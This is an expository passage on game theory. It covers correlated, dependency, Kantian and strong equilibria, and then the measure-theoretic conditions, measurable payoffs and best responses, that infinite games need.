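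In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, Arrow and Debreu (1954) used the theorem to show that prices can balance supply and demand in every market at once. Their game has consumers, producers and a fictitious player who sets prices and whose payoff is the value of excess demand. Only the consumers' options depend on the other players. A consumer's budget set can change abruptly if their income only just covers the cheapest possible basket, so the paper's first theorem assumes that everyone starts with some of every commodity to sell. Arrow and Debreu call this assumption "clearly unrealistic", and their second theorem replaces it with the assumption that everyone can supply some productive kind of labour.

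In the cake example, one constraint applies to all players together. Rosen studied games of this kind in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965). In his games, each player's payoff is concave in their own action, so equal increases in the action add less and less to the payoff or reduce it more and more. The paper *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* reduces such a game to an ordinary one and derives Rosen's existence result from Arrow and Debreu's.

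Rosen also gave a way to select one equilibrium by assigning weights to the players. Suppose the payoffs in the cake example are instead 2x_i − x_i², so that each further slice is worth less. Every full division is still an equilibrium. If each player's payoff is reduced by 1 per unit of cake they take, each wants exactly half, and this is the equilibrium that equal weights select. If player 1 has twice the weight, player 1's reduction per unit is half of player 2's, and player 1 takes 2/3 of the cake. Doubling player 1's payoffs has the same effect as doubling their weight, so the selection requires comparing the players' payoffs, which the definition of equilibrium does not.

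### Shared signals

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on.

| | Player 2: swerve | Player 2: straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Player 1: straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two pure equilibria, and in each, exactly one driver swerves. In its mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

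Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, adds a device that picks one of the three profiles without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately recommends to each driver their part of it. A driver who hears "straight" knows that the other has heard "swerve", so obeying yields 7 and swerving would yield 6. A driver who hears "swerve" considers it equally likely that the other has heard "swerve" or "straight", so obeying yields (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and driving straight would yield (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Each driver therefore does best to obey if the other does, and each has an expected payoff of (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. No lottery over Nash equilibria gives both drivers this much, because the two payoffs in a Nash equilibrium of this game sum to at most 28/3, compared with 10 under the device.

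The recommendations have to be private. If both drivers knew that the device had picked (swerve, swerve), each would drive straight on. The device can pick this profile more than a third of the time, but not more than half. Above one half, a driver told to swerve would be confident enough that the other would swerve to drive straight on instead. At one half, with the other two profiles equally likely, each driver's expected payoff is 5.25.

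In general, a probability distribution p over action profiles is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative b_i,

Σ_{a_-i} p(a_i, a_-i) · [u_i(a_i, a_-i) − u_i(b_i, a_-i)] ≥ 0.

A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which p is a product of independent mixed strategies. Letting the players observe more than a recommended action makes no difference in finite games but can in infinite ones.

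As with correlated beliefs, these inequalities are linear for any number of players, so linear programming can find a correlated equilibrium efficiently from the payoff table. Forges and Ray (2024), in *'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'*, also point to elementary existence proofs that use linear duality instead of a fixed-point theorem. Learning is also easier, because under a simple procedure called regret matching, the frequencies of the profiles played converge to the set of correlated equilibria.

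In the contribution game, a public lottery can determine who abstains. Each player then has an expected payoff of 7/3, and nobody wants to deviate after the draw. But no signal can produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who hears "cooperate" does better by defecting, whatever the other player has heard.

A correlated equilibrium does not require an actual device. Aumann proved that if players have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each maximizes their expected payoff given their information, the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger later gave stricter conditions for Nash equilibrium, which also require players to know one another's conjectures.

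Forges and Ray review experiments on whether people follow the recommendations of such devices. In one experiment with the game Chicken, subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations when these formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% when they did not.

Players can sometimes do better still if they commit to a device before hearing its recommendation. A distribution that everyone would accept on these terms is called a coarse correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray give this example:

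| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions leaves only Top and Left, so the only correlated equilibrium gives each player 3. A device that picks each of the three profiles on the diagonal from top left to bottom right with probability 1/3 would give each player 4 on average. A player who refuses the device while the other accepts it gets at most 8/3 on average. But in an experiment with similar games, fewer than 10% of pairs accepted such a device, although about 70% of subjects accepted an equivalent lottery when deciding only for themselves.

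### Inference from one's own choice

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, and suppose that the other player's action matches one's own with probability r, whichever action one takes. The expected payoffs conditional on each action are

- for cooperating, 3r;
- for defecting, r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r.

Cooperation has the higher conditional expectation when r is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest conditional expectation, so it recommends cooperating in this case.

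Causal decision theorists object that the match may exist without either player influencing the other. Suppose both players come from the same town, one of the two described earlier, with cooperating in place of contributing. The chance of a match is then 0.82, so cooperators earn 2.46 on average and defectors 1.72. But if the other player cooperates with probability q, any player would earn 1 + q more by defecting than by cooperating. The difference is 1.9 in the cooperative town, where q is 0.9, and 1.1 in the other, where q is 0.1. Cooperators do better on average only because more of them come from the cooperative town, and choosing to cooperate does not change which town a player comes from.

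An evidential decision theorist can reply that people who reason this way still end up with less on average. The causal theorist answers that these people usually faced less cooperative partners, which they could not help. In this example, the disagreement disappears if the players know which town they come from, because their own choice then gives them no further evidence about the other player.

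### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made conditional expectations the basis of an equilibrium concept. According to Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, he introduced it in 2003 to rationalize cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A joint distribution p is a dependency equilibrium if, for every player i, every action a_i that has positive probability and every alternative b_i,

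Σ_{a_-i} p(a_-i | a_i) · u_i(a_i, a_-i) ≥ Σ_{a_-i} p(a_-i | b_i) · u_i(b_i, a_-i).

The condition for a correlated equilibrium has p(a_-i | a_i) on both sides, because disobeying a recommendation does not change what the other players have heard. In a dependency equilibrium, a player who considers a different action also revises their expectations about the others.

If b_i has probability 0, the conditional probabilities on the right are undefined. Spohn handles this by taking limits of distributions in which every action has positive probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) instead states the definition with "completed" conditionals, which also specify what to expect after an action that never occurs. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that under a slightly stricter treatment of these cases, some Nash equilibria are not dependency equilibria.

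With Spohn's limits, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a dependency equilibrium. Each player expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, because in the rare cases where one defects, the other almost always does too. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, and so is the distribution that gives the two matching profiles probability 5/14 each and the other two 1/7 each. The chance of a match is then 5/7, and both actions have a conditional expected payoff of 15/7.

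The concept assumes that players should use conditional probabilities, so it does not answer the causal objection. It also allows many outcomes. Portakal and Sturmfels (2022), in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria*, consider a couple choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, they get 3 and 2, if both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 and 3, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The dependency equilibria in which every profile has positive probability form a line. Along this line, the probability t that both choose Bach equals the probability that both choose Stravinsky, and t can be anything between 0 and 0.4. Each person's expected payoff is 5t, so it ranges from almost 0 to almost 2, whereas the mixed Nash equilibrium gives each person 1.2.

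If a game with three players and two actions each has any dependency equilibria in which every profile has positive probability, its dependency equilibria normally form a four-dimensional set. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies a way to narrow this set by using a graph to specify which players' actions may depend on one another.

### Translucent players

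In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) allow a player to believe that changing their own action would change what the others do. They call such players translucent, in contrast to the opaque players of traditional game theory. For example, someone who decides to betray a partner may show it in their face. Suppose both players plan to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each believes that if they switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability t and defect as well. Switching would yield an expected payoff of 5 − 4t, compared with 3 for cooperating, so cooperating is better if t is greater than 1/2. If the players' beliefs are true, the causal objection does not apply, because changing one's action would affect the other player's.

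Halpern and Pass assume that everyone is rational, that each player believes the others would remain rational even if that player switched strategies, and so on. They show that the strategies consistent with these assumptions are those that survive repeated deletion of minimax dominated strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other strategy. Cooperation survives because it can yield 3 and defection can yield as little as 1. But defection survives too, as do both actions in the contribution game, so the theory often predicts little.

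A traditional game theorist might reply that if players can read each other's intentions, the game should include this as a signal. Suppose player 2 sees player 1's intention before choosing. Defecting still gives player 2 a higher payoff whatever they see, so cooperation fails. Cooperation requires each player to believe that the other would react if they changed their plan. It is hard to see what could justify that belief when two people submit sealed choices from separate rooms.

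### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer proposed that people sometimes ask which action they would like everyone to take. *Peer-to-Peer Network* (2023) defines a simple Kantian equilibrium of a symmetric game as a profile in which everyone uses the strategy that would be best if all used the same one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players cooperate and each gets 3 instead of 1. In the contribution game, everyone contributes with probability 0.94 and has an expected payoff of about 2.03, compared with 1.87 in the best symmetric Nash equilibrium.

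When actions are amounts, such as contributions, players can apply a similar test without being identical. *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria* (2026) gives Roemer's definition. A profile x* is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if, for every player i and every factor c ≥ 0,

u_i(x*) ≥ u_i(c·x*).

The condition is that no player would want everyone to scale their actions up or down in the same proportion. It always holds when everyone's action is 0, because scaling 0 changes nothing.

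Suppose two players each have 4 units and contribute x_1 and x_2 to a public good. With X = x_1 + x_2, their payoffs are 3√X − x_1 and √X − x_2. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 contributes 2.25 and player 2 nothing. In the Kantian equilibrium with positive contributions, player 1 contributes 3 and player 2 1. If both scaled these amounts by c, their payoffs would be 6√c − 3c and 2√c − c, which are both highest at c = 1. The total contribution of 4 also maximizes the sum of their payoffs.

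The most common objection to Kantian optimization is that each player can gain by free-riding. At (3,1), player 2 gets 1, but would get about 1.73 by contributing nothing. Roemer's players do not expect others to copy them, so the causal objection does not apply to them, but they follow a norm instead of choosing a best response. Whether following the norm is rational is still disputed. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (2026) examines whether Kantians can avoid exploitation by players who best respond, without abandoning the Kantian test, and finds that this depends on how they formulate the test.

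Another objection is that the Kantian equilibrium depends on how the actions are described. If the players in the example choose how much to keep instead of how much to contribute, the Nash equilibrium stays the same. But scaling the amounts kept is different from scaling the contributions, so in the Kantian equilibrium player 1 now keeps 3 and player 2 keeps 1. Player 2 therefore contributes 3, although player 1 values the good three times as much. Player 1's payoff rises from 3 to 5, and player 2's falls from 1 to −1, which is less than player 2 would get if nobody contributed.

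*The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026) concludes that anyone applying the concept must state which description they use. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) shows that players with the same preferences but different endowments can have strictly opposed interests in the choice of description. It also reports that Roemer stressed the need to coordinate on a description and argued that Kantian reasoning presupposes symmetry.

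### Joint deviations

Players who can talk may change their strategies together. In 1959, Aumann defined a strong equilibrium as a strategy profile in which no group of players can all do better by jointly changing their strategies while everyone else keeps theirs. A group can consist of one player, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

Of the nine Nash equilibria of the contribution game, only the three with exactly two contributors are strong. In these, the abstainer already gets 3, the highest payoff in the game, and the two contributors cannot both get more than 2 while the third player abstains. In each of the other six, some group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. From (N,N,N), for example, any two players can gain 2 each by both contributing. In the equilibrium where player 1 contributes for certain and the others contribute with probability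 2/3, players 2 and 3 can both gain by raising their probabilities to 5/6.

Many games have no strong equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. A strong equilibrium must withstand deviations by the group of all players, so none exists if, at every Nash equilibrium, all players could gain by changing their actions together.

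Conflicts between overlapping groups can also mean that no outcome is safe from a group deviating together. Suppose three players each name one of the others, and two players who name each other form a pair. In the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), the first player listed gets 2 and the second gets 1. Anyone not in a pair gets 0. If players 1 and 2 are paired, player 2 can switch to player 3, which raises player 2's payoff from 1 to 2 and player 3's from 0 to 1. Players 3 and 1 would then both gain by forming their own pair. Whichever pair forms, one of its members and the player left out can both do better together. Even if the players randomize independently, at least one pair can always gain by deviating together.

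A joint deviation may be unstable. If two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree to cooperate, each then gains by breaking the agreement. Coalition-proof equilibrium therefore counts only deviations that no smaller group of the deviators would want to abandon. Mutual defection meets this weaker requirement. Forges and Ray describe an experiment on a three-player version of matching pennies in which two players had the same interests and everyone could exchange messages beforehand. The results fitted a coalition-proof version of correlated equilibrium and clearly contradicted Nash equilibrium.

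## Why must payoff functions be measurable?

In a finite game, a player's expected payoff is the sum, over all action profiles, of each payoff times its probability. This formula fails when players choose from a continuous range, such as a price or a share of a cake. Suppose player 2 picks a number between 0 and 1 uniformly at random. Each single number has probability 0, so every term in the sum is 0, even if player 1's payoff is always 5. We instead have to assign probabilities to sets of actions, such as all the numbers between 0.2 and 0.5, and replace the sum with an integral. However, some sets can't be assigned a probability, and some payoff functions have no integral.

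### Which sets can have a probability?

The uniform distribution on [0,1) gives each interval a probability equal to its length. Ideally every other subset would have a probability too, and probabilities would be countably additive, meaning that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of disjoint sets add up to the probability of their union. In 1905, Giuseppe Vitali showed that this is impossible if shifting a set must leave its probability unchanged.

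Two numbers in [0,1) belong to the same class if their difference is rational. The set V contains one number chosen from each class. Shifting V by each rational number in [0,1), with numbers that pass 1 re-entering at 0, gives countably many disjoint copies that together cover [0,1). If V had a probability under the uniform distribution, every copy would have the same probability, and these probabilities would have to sum to 1. But the sum is 0 if that probability is 0 and infinite if it is positive, so V cannot have a probability.

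Dropping the requirement about shifts does not help much. *Measurable Cardinals* presents Stanisław Ulam's theorem that a countably additive probability on all subsets of a set, with probability 0 for each point, can exist only if there are "inaccessible" or "weakly inaccessible" infinite sizes. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove that sizes this large exist.

Mathematicians therefore specify which sets have a probability. These sets must form a σ-algebra, which means that the family contains the whole set, the complement of each member, and the union of every sequence of members. On the real line, the usual choice is the Borel sets, the smallest σ-algebra that contains all intervals.

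A payoff function u is measurable if, for every number t, the set of profiles where u is greater than t belongs to the σ-algebra, a definition that *On the validity of Tonelli's Theorem* (2026) states for functions in general. To see why the integral needs this, suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For any whole number n, the expected payoff is within 1/n of

(1/n) · [P(u > 1/n) + P(u > 2/n) + ... + P(u > n/n)],

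and the integral is the limit of this expression as n grows. If the sets in it have no probability, the expression has no meaning.

Many papers on infinite games assume that each action set is a Polish space. This is a space with a distance in which some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, and every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit. Examples include finite and countable sets, the real line and the set of all infinite sequences of whole numbers. The probability distributions on a Polish space also form a Polish space, so we can speak of Borel sets of beliefs too.

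### Independent mixtures and the order of averaging

Let B_1 be a measurable set of player 1's actions and B_2 a measurable set of player 2's. The profiles in which both players choose from these sets form a "rectangle", B_1 × B_2. If the players mix independently, the rectangle's probability is σ_1(B_1) · σ_2(B_2). The product σ-algebra is the smallest σ-algebra that contains all such rectangles. The product measure of the two mixtures is the only probability distribution on this σ-algebra that gives each rectangle this probability. A payoff function is jointly measurable if it is measurable with respect to the product σ-algebra.

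Suppose player 1 gets 1 if their number x is below player 2's number y, and 0 otherwise. The profiles where player 1 wins form a triangle in the unit square. Since x < y exactly when x < q < y for some rational q, the triangle is a union of countably many rectangles, one for each q, so the payoff function is jointly measurable. If both players choose uniformly, player 1 wins with probability 1 − x for a given x and with probability y for a given y, and both average to an expected payoff of 1/2.

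By Fubini's theorem, if a payoff function is bounded and jointly measurable, we can average over the two players' actions in either order and get the integral over the product measure. We need both orders because player 1 compares actions x by averaging over player 2's choices, while player 2 compares actions y by averaging over player 1's. In a finite game, switching the order only rearranges a finite sum.

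The payoffs must not be too large, either. Suppose each player independently chooses a positive integer, with probability 1/2^n of choosing n. Player 1 gets 4^n if both choose n, loses 2 · 4^n if player 1 chooses n + 1 and player 2 chooses n, and gets 0 otherwise. Each gain times its probability is 1, and each loss times its probability is −1. If we average over player 1's choice first, every gain cancels a loss and the result is 0, but if we average over player 2's choice first, the gain at (1,1) is left uncancelled and the result is 1. Bounded payoffs avoid this problem, so all payoffs below are bounded.

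If every action set is finite or countable, and all its subsets are measurable, then every payoff function is jointly measurable. This is because each single profile is a measurable rectangle, and every set of profiles is a countable union of single profiles and is therefore measurable.

Product measures also exist for an infinite sequence of players. In *Approximations of expectations under infinite product measures*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2025) study how low infinitely many independent opponents can hold one player's payoff. If that player has finitely many actions, the opponents can do just as well when only finitely many of them randomize. This can fail if the player has infinitely many actions. Suppose each opponent chooses 0 or 1, and the player names one opponent and guesses that opponent's choice. If all the opponents flip coins, the player is right half the time.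 If only finitely many do, a best response is to name an opponent who doesn't randomize and guess that opponent's choice, which is always right.

### A game in which both players expect to win

The continuum hypothesis states that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. ZFC can neither prove nor refute it. If it is true, we can order the numbers in [0,1], though not by size, so that each has only countably many predecessors.

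Player 1 wins if x precedes y in this order, and player 2 wins otherwise. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Both players choose uniformly. For any fixed y, only countably many numbers precede it, and a countable set has probability 0, so averaging over x first gives player 1 an expected payoff of 0. For any fixed x, all but countably many numbers come after it, so averaging over y first gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1.

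Each player would calculate that every number wins with probability 1 against an opponent who chooses uniformly. Each calculation is valid, because the payoff is a measurable function of either player's action when the other's is fixed. But the payoff function is not jointly measurable. If it were, then by Fubini's theorem the average payoff would be the same whichever player's action was averaged over first.

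Chris Freiling used a similar idea to argue against the continuum hypothesis. Two people throw darts at [0,1] without seeing each other's throws, and a rule assigns a set of probability 0 to each number. Freiling proposed as an axiom that the darts can always land so that neither is in the set assigned to the other. But if the rule assigns each number its predecessors, one of any two different numbers is always in the other's set, so accepting the axiom means rejecting the continuum hypothesis. *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician* (2026) explains that ZFC cannot prove the axiom, because Gödel constructed models of ZFC in which the continuum hypothesis is true. When the rule is jointly measurable, Fubini's theorem shows that two random darts almost surely avoid each other's sets. A stronger version of the axiom, with infinitely many darts, contradicts the axiom of choice.

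On other action sets, the same failure occurs without the continuum hypothesis. ZFC implies that there is an uncountable ordered set in which every element has only countably many predecessors. We can give every countable subset of this set probability 0 and every subset with a countable complement probability 1, and repeat the calculation. Harvey Friedman showed, however, that for the uniform distribution on [0,1], ZFC has models in which the two averages are equal whenever both exist.

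The payoff function may not be measurable even if the two averages are equal. In 1920, Wacław Sierpiński constructed a non-measurable set in the plane that meets every straight line in at most two points. *CNED sets* (2023) notes that he used the axiom of choice but not the continuum hypothesis. Suppose player 1 gets 1 if (x, y) belongs to such a set in the unit square, and 0 otherwise. Both orders of averaging give 0, but the event that player 1 gets 1 has no probability.

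### When a matching game is not measurable

Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If they choose real numbers, this payoff function is jointly measurable, because two numbers differ exactly when some rational number lies between them. But if each player has more actions than there are real numbers, the function is not jointly measurable, even when every subset of each action set is measurable.

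If there are more actions than real numbers, the set of matching profiles cannot belong to the product σ-algebra. For any set in the product σ-algebra, there is a countable list of measurable sets of actions such that whether a profile belongs depends only on which sets in the list contain each player's action. There are only as many ways to be in or out of countably many sets as there are real numbers, so two different actions x and y must belong to exactly the same sets in the list. A set in the product σ-algebra that contains (x, x) therefore also contains (x, y), so it cannot be the set of matching profiles. *Lecture notes* (2026) gives the exact condition for the set of matching profiles to be measurable, which is that some countable list of measurable sets must distinguish every pair of actions. *Measures and all that* (2014) proves the same limit on the number of actions.

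Action sets this large can arise when actions are complete plans. If player 2 sees a number between 0 and 1 and then answers yes or no, a plan specifies an answer for every number, and there are more such plans than real numbers. If we allow only Borel measurable plans, there are exactly as many plans as real numbers.

Another way to avoid the measurability requirement is to assume only that probabilities are finitely additive, which allows every subset to have one. *Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2020) takes this approach to sets of players, on the grounds that measurability artificially limits what independent players can do.

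### Measurable payoffs without measurable best responses

A jointly measurable payoff function gives every action s an expected payoff u(s, μ) under every belief μ. The highest payoff a player can attain, or approach if no action attains it, is

v(μ) = sup_s u(s, μ).

For v to be measurable, the set of beliefs with v(μ) > c must be measurable for every number c. A belief belongs to this set if at least one action s has u(s, μ) > c. If we plot the pairs (s, μ) with u(s, μ) > c, with beliefs along the horizontal axis, the set is the projection, or shadow, of the plotted region on that axis.

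With countably many actions, the projection is measurable because it is a union of countably many measurable sets, one for each action. The same reasoning works if payoffs vary continuously with the player's own action, because we then need to check only a countable set of actions that comes arbitrarily close to all the others. *Stochastic Optimal Control with Measurable Coefficients and Applications* (De Feo, 2025) uses this shortcut for decisions made continuously over time.

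Without continuity, the projection may not be a Borel set. Henri Lebesgue thought it obvious that the projection of a Borel set in the plane is Borel. El Karoui and Tan (2013) recount in *Capacities, Measurable Selection & Dynamic Programming Part I* that Mikhail Souslin discovered this is wrong and then developed the theory of analytic sets, which are the projections of Borel sets. The complement of an analytic set is called co-analytic.

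Every analytic set is universally measurable, which means that for every probability distribution on the Borel sets, it differs from some Borel set only within a set of probability 0. Analytic sets therefore still have probabilities, and the function v has an expected value under any distribution over beliefs, although it may not be Borel measurable.

The same difficulty affects the best-response relation, the set of pairs (s, μ) in which s is a best response to μ. A pair is outside the relation exactly when some action t earns more than s under μ, so the complement is a projection. The relation is therefore co-analytic when payoffs are Borel.

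In December 2025, Zoble proved that it is Borel for payoffs of Baire class one on locally compact Polish spaces. A function is of Baire class one if it is the pointwise limit of a sequence of continuous functions, and of Baire class two if it is the pointwise limit of a sequence of functions of class one. A space is locally compact if every point has a compact neighbourhood, as every point of the real line does.

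Class one includes many payoff functions with jumps. In a contest where players 1 and 2 choose numbers x and y, the player with the higher number gets 1, the other gets 0, and each gets 1/2 in a tie. Player 1's payoff jumps where x = y, but it is the pointwise limit, as n grows, of the continuous functions 1/2 + n(x − y), cut off below at 0 and above at 1.

On the real line, the proof shows that countably many checks are enough to decide whether s is a best response. Let u_1, u_2, ... be continuous functions with limit u. If an action t earns more than s, there is a rational number p between their payoffs, and u_n(t, μ) is at least p for all n from some N onwards. So to show that s is a best response, we need to rule out such a t in every closed interval with rational endpoints, for every rational p above the payoff of s and every N.

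For each n, the actions within one interval that satisfy u_n(t, μ) ≥ p form a compact set. If no action belongs to all these sets from stage N onwards, compactness implies that finitely many of them have no action in common. Because the functions u_n are continuous, we can verify this by checking only rational actions.

### A branch and a tree

The best-response relation may not be Borel even when the payoffs are. In Zoble's example, player 1 names an infinite sequence of natural numbers and player 2 names a tree, meaning a set of finite sequences that contains every initial part of each of its sequences. Player 1 gets 1 if their sequence is an infinite branch of the tree, that is, if every finite initial part of it is in the tree, and 0 otherwise.

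This payoff function is of Baire class one. If a sequence is not a branch of the tree, some finite initial part of it is missing from the tree, which is enough to show that player 1 gets 0. Best responses are more complicated. A sequence that is not a branch earns 0, so it is a best response to the tree exactly when the tree has no infinite branches. The set of trees without infinite branches is a standard example of a co-analytic set that is not Borel.

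The difficulty arises because the next term of a sequence can take infinitely many values. A tree can therefore contain sequences of every finite length and still have no infinite branch. For example, for each n, it might contain a path that starts with the number n and stops after n steps. If the sequences contained only 0s and 1s, any tree with sequences of every length would also have an infinite branch, so we could check the lengths one by one. Infinite sequences of 0s and 1s form a compact space, but infinite sequences of natural numbers do not even form a locally compact one, so Zoble's theorem does not apply to them.

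Zoble encoded the sequences and trees as irrational numbers, which turned the example into a game where both players choose real numbers. The payoff function of this game is of Baire class two, and the best-response relation is still not Borel. The theorem therefore cannot be extended from class one to class two, even on the real line.

### When must the choice of a best response be measurable?

Measurability matters when a player's action depends on something random and we want to calculate the expected payoff from the resulting rule. A player with a single known belief needs only one best response, so that choice does not require measurability.

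Suppose player 1 chooses x uniformly from [0,1), and player 2 sees x and then chooses 0 or 1. Player 1's payoff is the number player 2 chooses. Player 2 always gets the same payoff, so every plan is a best response for player 2, including choosing 1 exactly when x belongs to Vitali's set V. But if player 2 follows this plan, player 1's expected payoff is undefined, because V is not measurable.

Selection theorems show when a measurable choice is possible. If the best responses to each x form a compact set of numbers, player 2 can always choose the lowest. A theorem by Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski guarantees a measurable choice when the sets are closed and vary measurably with x. *Aggregate Preferred Correspondence and the Existence of a MREE* (2012) states this theorem for points in finitely many dimensions. The Jankov–von Neumann theorem does not require closed sets. For any Borel set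 of pairs (x, a), it gives a universally measurable rule that chooses an a paired with x whenever there is one.

El Karoui and Tan use results of this kind to show that, for any ε > 0, a player has a universally measurable plan that comes within ε of the highest attainable payoff at every x. If a best response exists for every x and the distribution of x is fixed, a measurable plan can also choose an exact best response with probability 1. This is because the highest attainable payoff equals some Borel function with probability 1. The pairs at which the player's payoff equals this function form a Borel set, so the Jankov–von Neumann theorem applies.

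A player who commits to a measurable plan in advance can therefore match, or come arbitrarily close to, the average payoff of one who sees x before choosing. This supports the traditional view that a player loses nothing by choosing a complete plan at the outset. It also justifies dynamic programming, in which a planner first finds good actions for each situation that might arise tomorrow, then averages over those situations to decide what to do today.

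Measurable best responses do not guarantee a measurable equilibrium. In a Bayesian game, players receive private information before acting, and a strategy assigns an action or mixture to each piece of information. Hellman and Levy (2019) report that in 2003 Robert Simon found a three-player Bayesian game with no measurable equilibrium. Each player has only two actions, and under the axiom of choice the game has many equilibria that are not measurable. In 2014, Hellman found a two-player game with no measurable approximate equilibrium when the permitted error is small enough.

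*Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory* (2025) describes a result by Levy about families of games whose payoffs depend on a parameter in a Borel measurable way. Even if every game in the family has an equilibrium, ZFC does not determine whether we can choose one as a measurable function of the parameter. This is true even for zero-sum games with mixed strategies.

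### Rationalizability and complete sets of beliefs

The rationalizable actions are those left after repeatedly deleting actions that are never best responses. This procedure is meant to represent players who are rational and have common belief in rationality. An action is consistent with these assumptions if it is a best response to a belief about the opponent's actions, and that belief is part of a complete set of beliefs in which the player is certain that the opponent is also choosing a best response, certain that the opponent is certain of the same about the player, and so on.

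In finite games, the actions that meet this standard are exactly the rationalizable ones. To show that a rationalizable action meets it, we must build the complete set of beliefs. The action is a best response to some belief about the opponent's rationalizable actions, and each of those actions is also a best response to some belief. We therefore choose one supporting belief for each of the opponent's rationalizable actions. If there are uncountably many actions, this choice must be measurable to give a joint probability distribution over the opponent's actions and the beliefs that support them.

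Itai Arieli proved in 2010 that the two notions coincide for bounded continuous payoffs on Polish spaces. Zoble extended this to payoffs of Baire class one on locally compact Polish spaces. Zoble also has a proof for all bounded Borel payoffs, but it assumes an axiom that goes beyond ZFC. The axiom applies to games in which two players take turns naming numbers forever and the resulting sequence determines who wins. It states that one player has a winning strategy whenever the set of winning sequences belongs to a certain class, much wider than the Borel sets.

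Under the continuum hypothesis, Zoble constructed a game with universally measurable best-response relations in which the two notions differ. Both players choose from [0,2], and the game treats them alike. The payoffs use a function φ that assigns a number in [0,1] to each x in (0,1]:

- choosing an x in (0,1] pays 2 if the opponent chooses φ(x), and 0 otherwise;
- choosing 0 pays 1 if the opponent's number is at most 1, and 0 otherwise.

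Numbers above 1 are never best responses, but Zoble set the payoffs so that choosing one often gives a higher payoff than the other choices. As a result, 0 is a best response only to the belief that the opponent chooses uniformly from [0,1], and each x in (0,1] is a best response only to the certain belief that the opponent will choose φ(x).

Every number in [0,1] is rationalizable, because each has a supporting belief that involves only numbers in [0,1]. But a complete set of beliefs supporting 0 would have to combine the uniform belief with, for each x, the only belief that supports x. The player would need a probability distribution over pairs (x, φ(x)) in which x is uniform. If φ were measurable, we could get one by drawing x uniformly and calculating φ(x). Zoble used the continuum hypothesis to construct a φ so irregular that no such distribution exists.

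Without a measurability condition, the two notions differ for some bounded payoffs. Any non-measurable set of numbers yields such a payoff, and ZFC proves that non-measurable sets exist.

### Two definitions of correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, a device privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody wants to disobey. Zoble (2026), in *Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria*, compares two ways to make this precise:

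- Deviation stability: no player can raise their expected payoff with a measurable rule d that replaces each recommended action s with d(s).
- Conditional rationality: with probability 1, the action recommended to a player is a best response to the distribution of the opponent's action given that recommendation.

Conditional rationality always implies deviation stability, and the two conditions are equivalent in finite games. To prove the converse more generally, suppose that a player sometimes hears a recommendation that is not a best response. Some other action is then better, but the player needs a measurable way to choose among the better actions to turn these improvements into a profitable rule. If payoff functions are Borel, the pairs consisting of a recommendation and a better action form a Borel set. The Jankov–von Neumann theorem then provides the rule, so the two conditions are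 equivalent.

Zoble proves in ZFC that the conditions can differ for universally measurable payoffs. A device flips a coin infinitely many times to produce a sequence x, which both players learn from their recommendations. Player 2 plays x and always gets 0. The device recommends that player 1 pass, which also pays 0. Player 1 could instead name a sequence y, which pays 1 if x belongs to a certain non-measurable set A and y = f(x), and 0 otherwise. The function f assigns a different sequence to each x in A, and all its values lie in a set that has probability 0 under every distribution without point masses.

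When x is in A, naming f(x) is better than passing, so conditional rationality fails. But any measurable rule names f(x) with probability 0, so no such rule earns more than 0 on average. If player 1 used f itself, their expected payoff would be undefined, because A is non-measurable and so has no probability. The example depends on this. If the set of recommendations that are not best responses must be measurable, it is consistent with ZFC that the two conditions always agree.

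Analytically measurable payoffs, which are measurable with respect to the σ-algebra generated by the analytic sets, lie between the Borel and the universally measurable ones. Whether the two conditions always agree for these payoffs depends on which axioms we add to ZFC. The conditions always agree if the continuum hypothesis is false and Martin's axiom holds. They can differ under Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which allows only sets that can be defined step by step from simpler ones.

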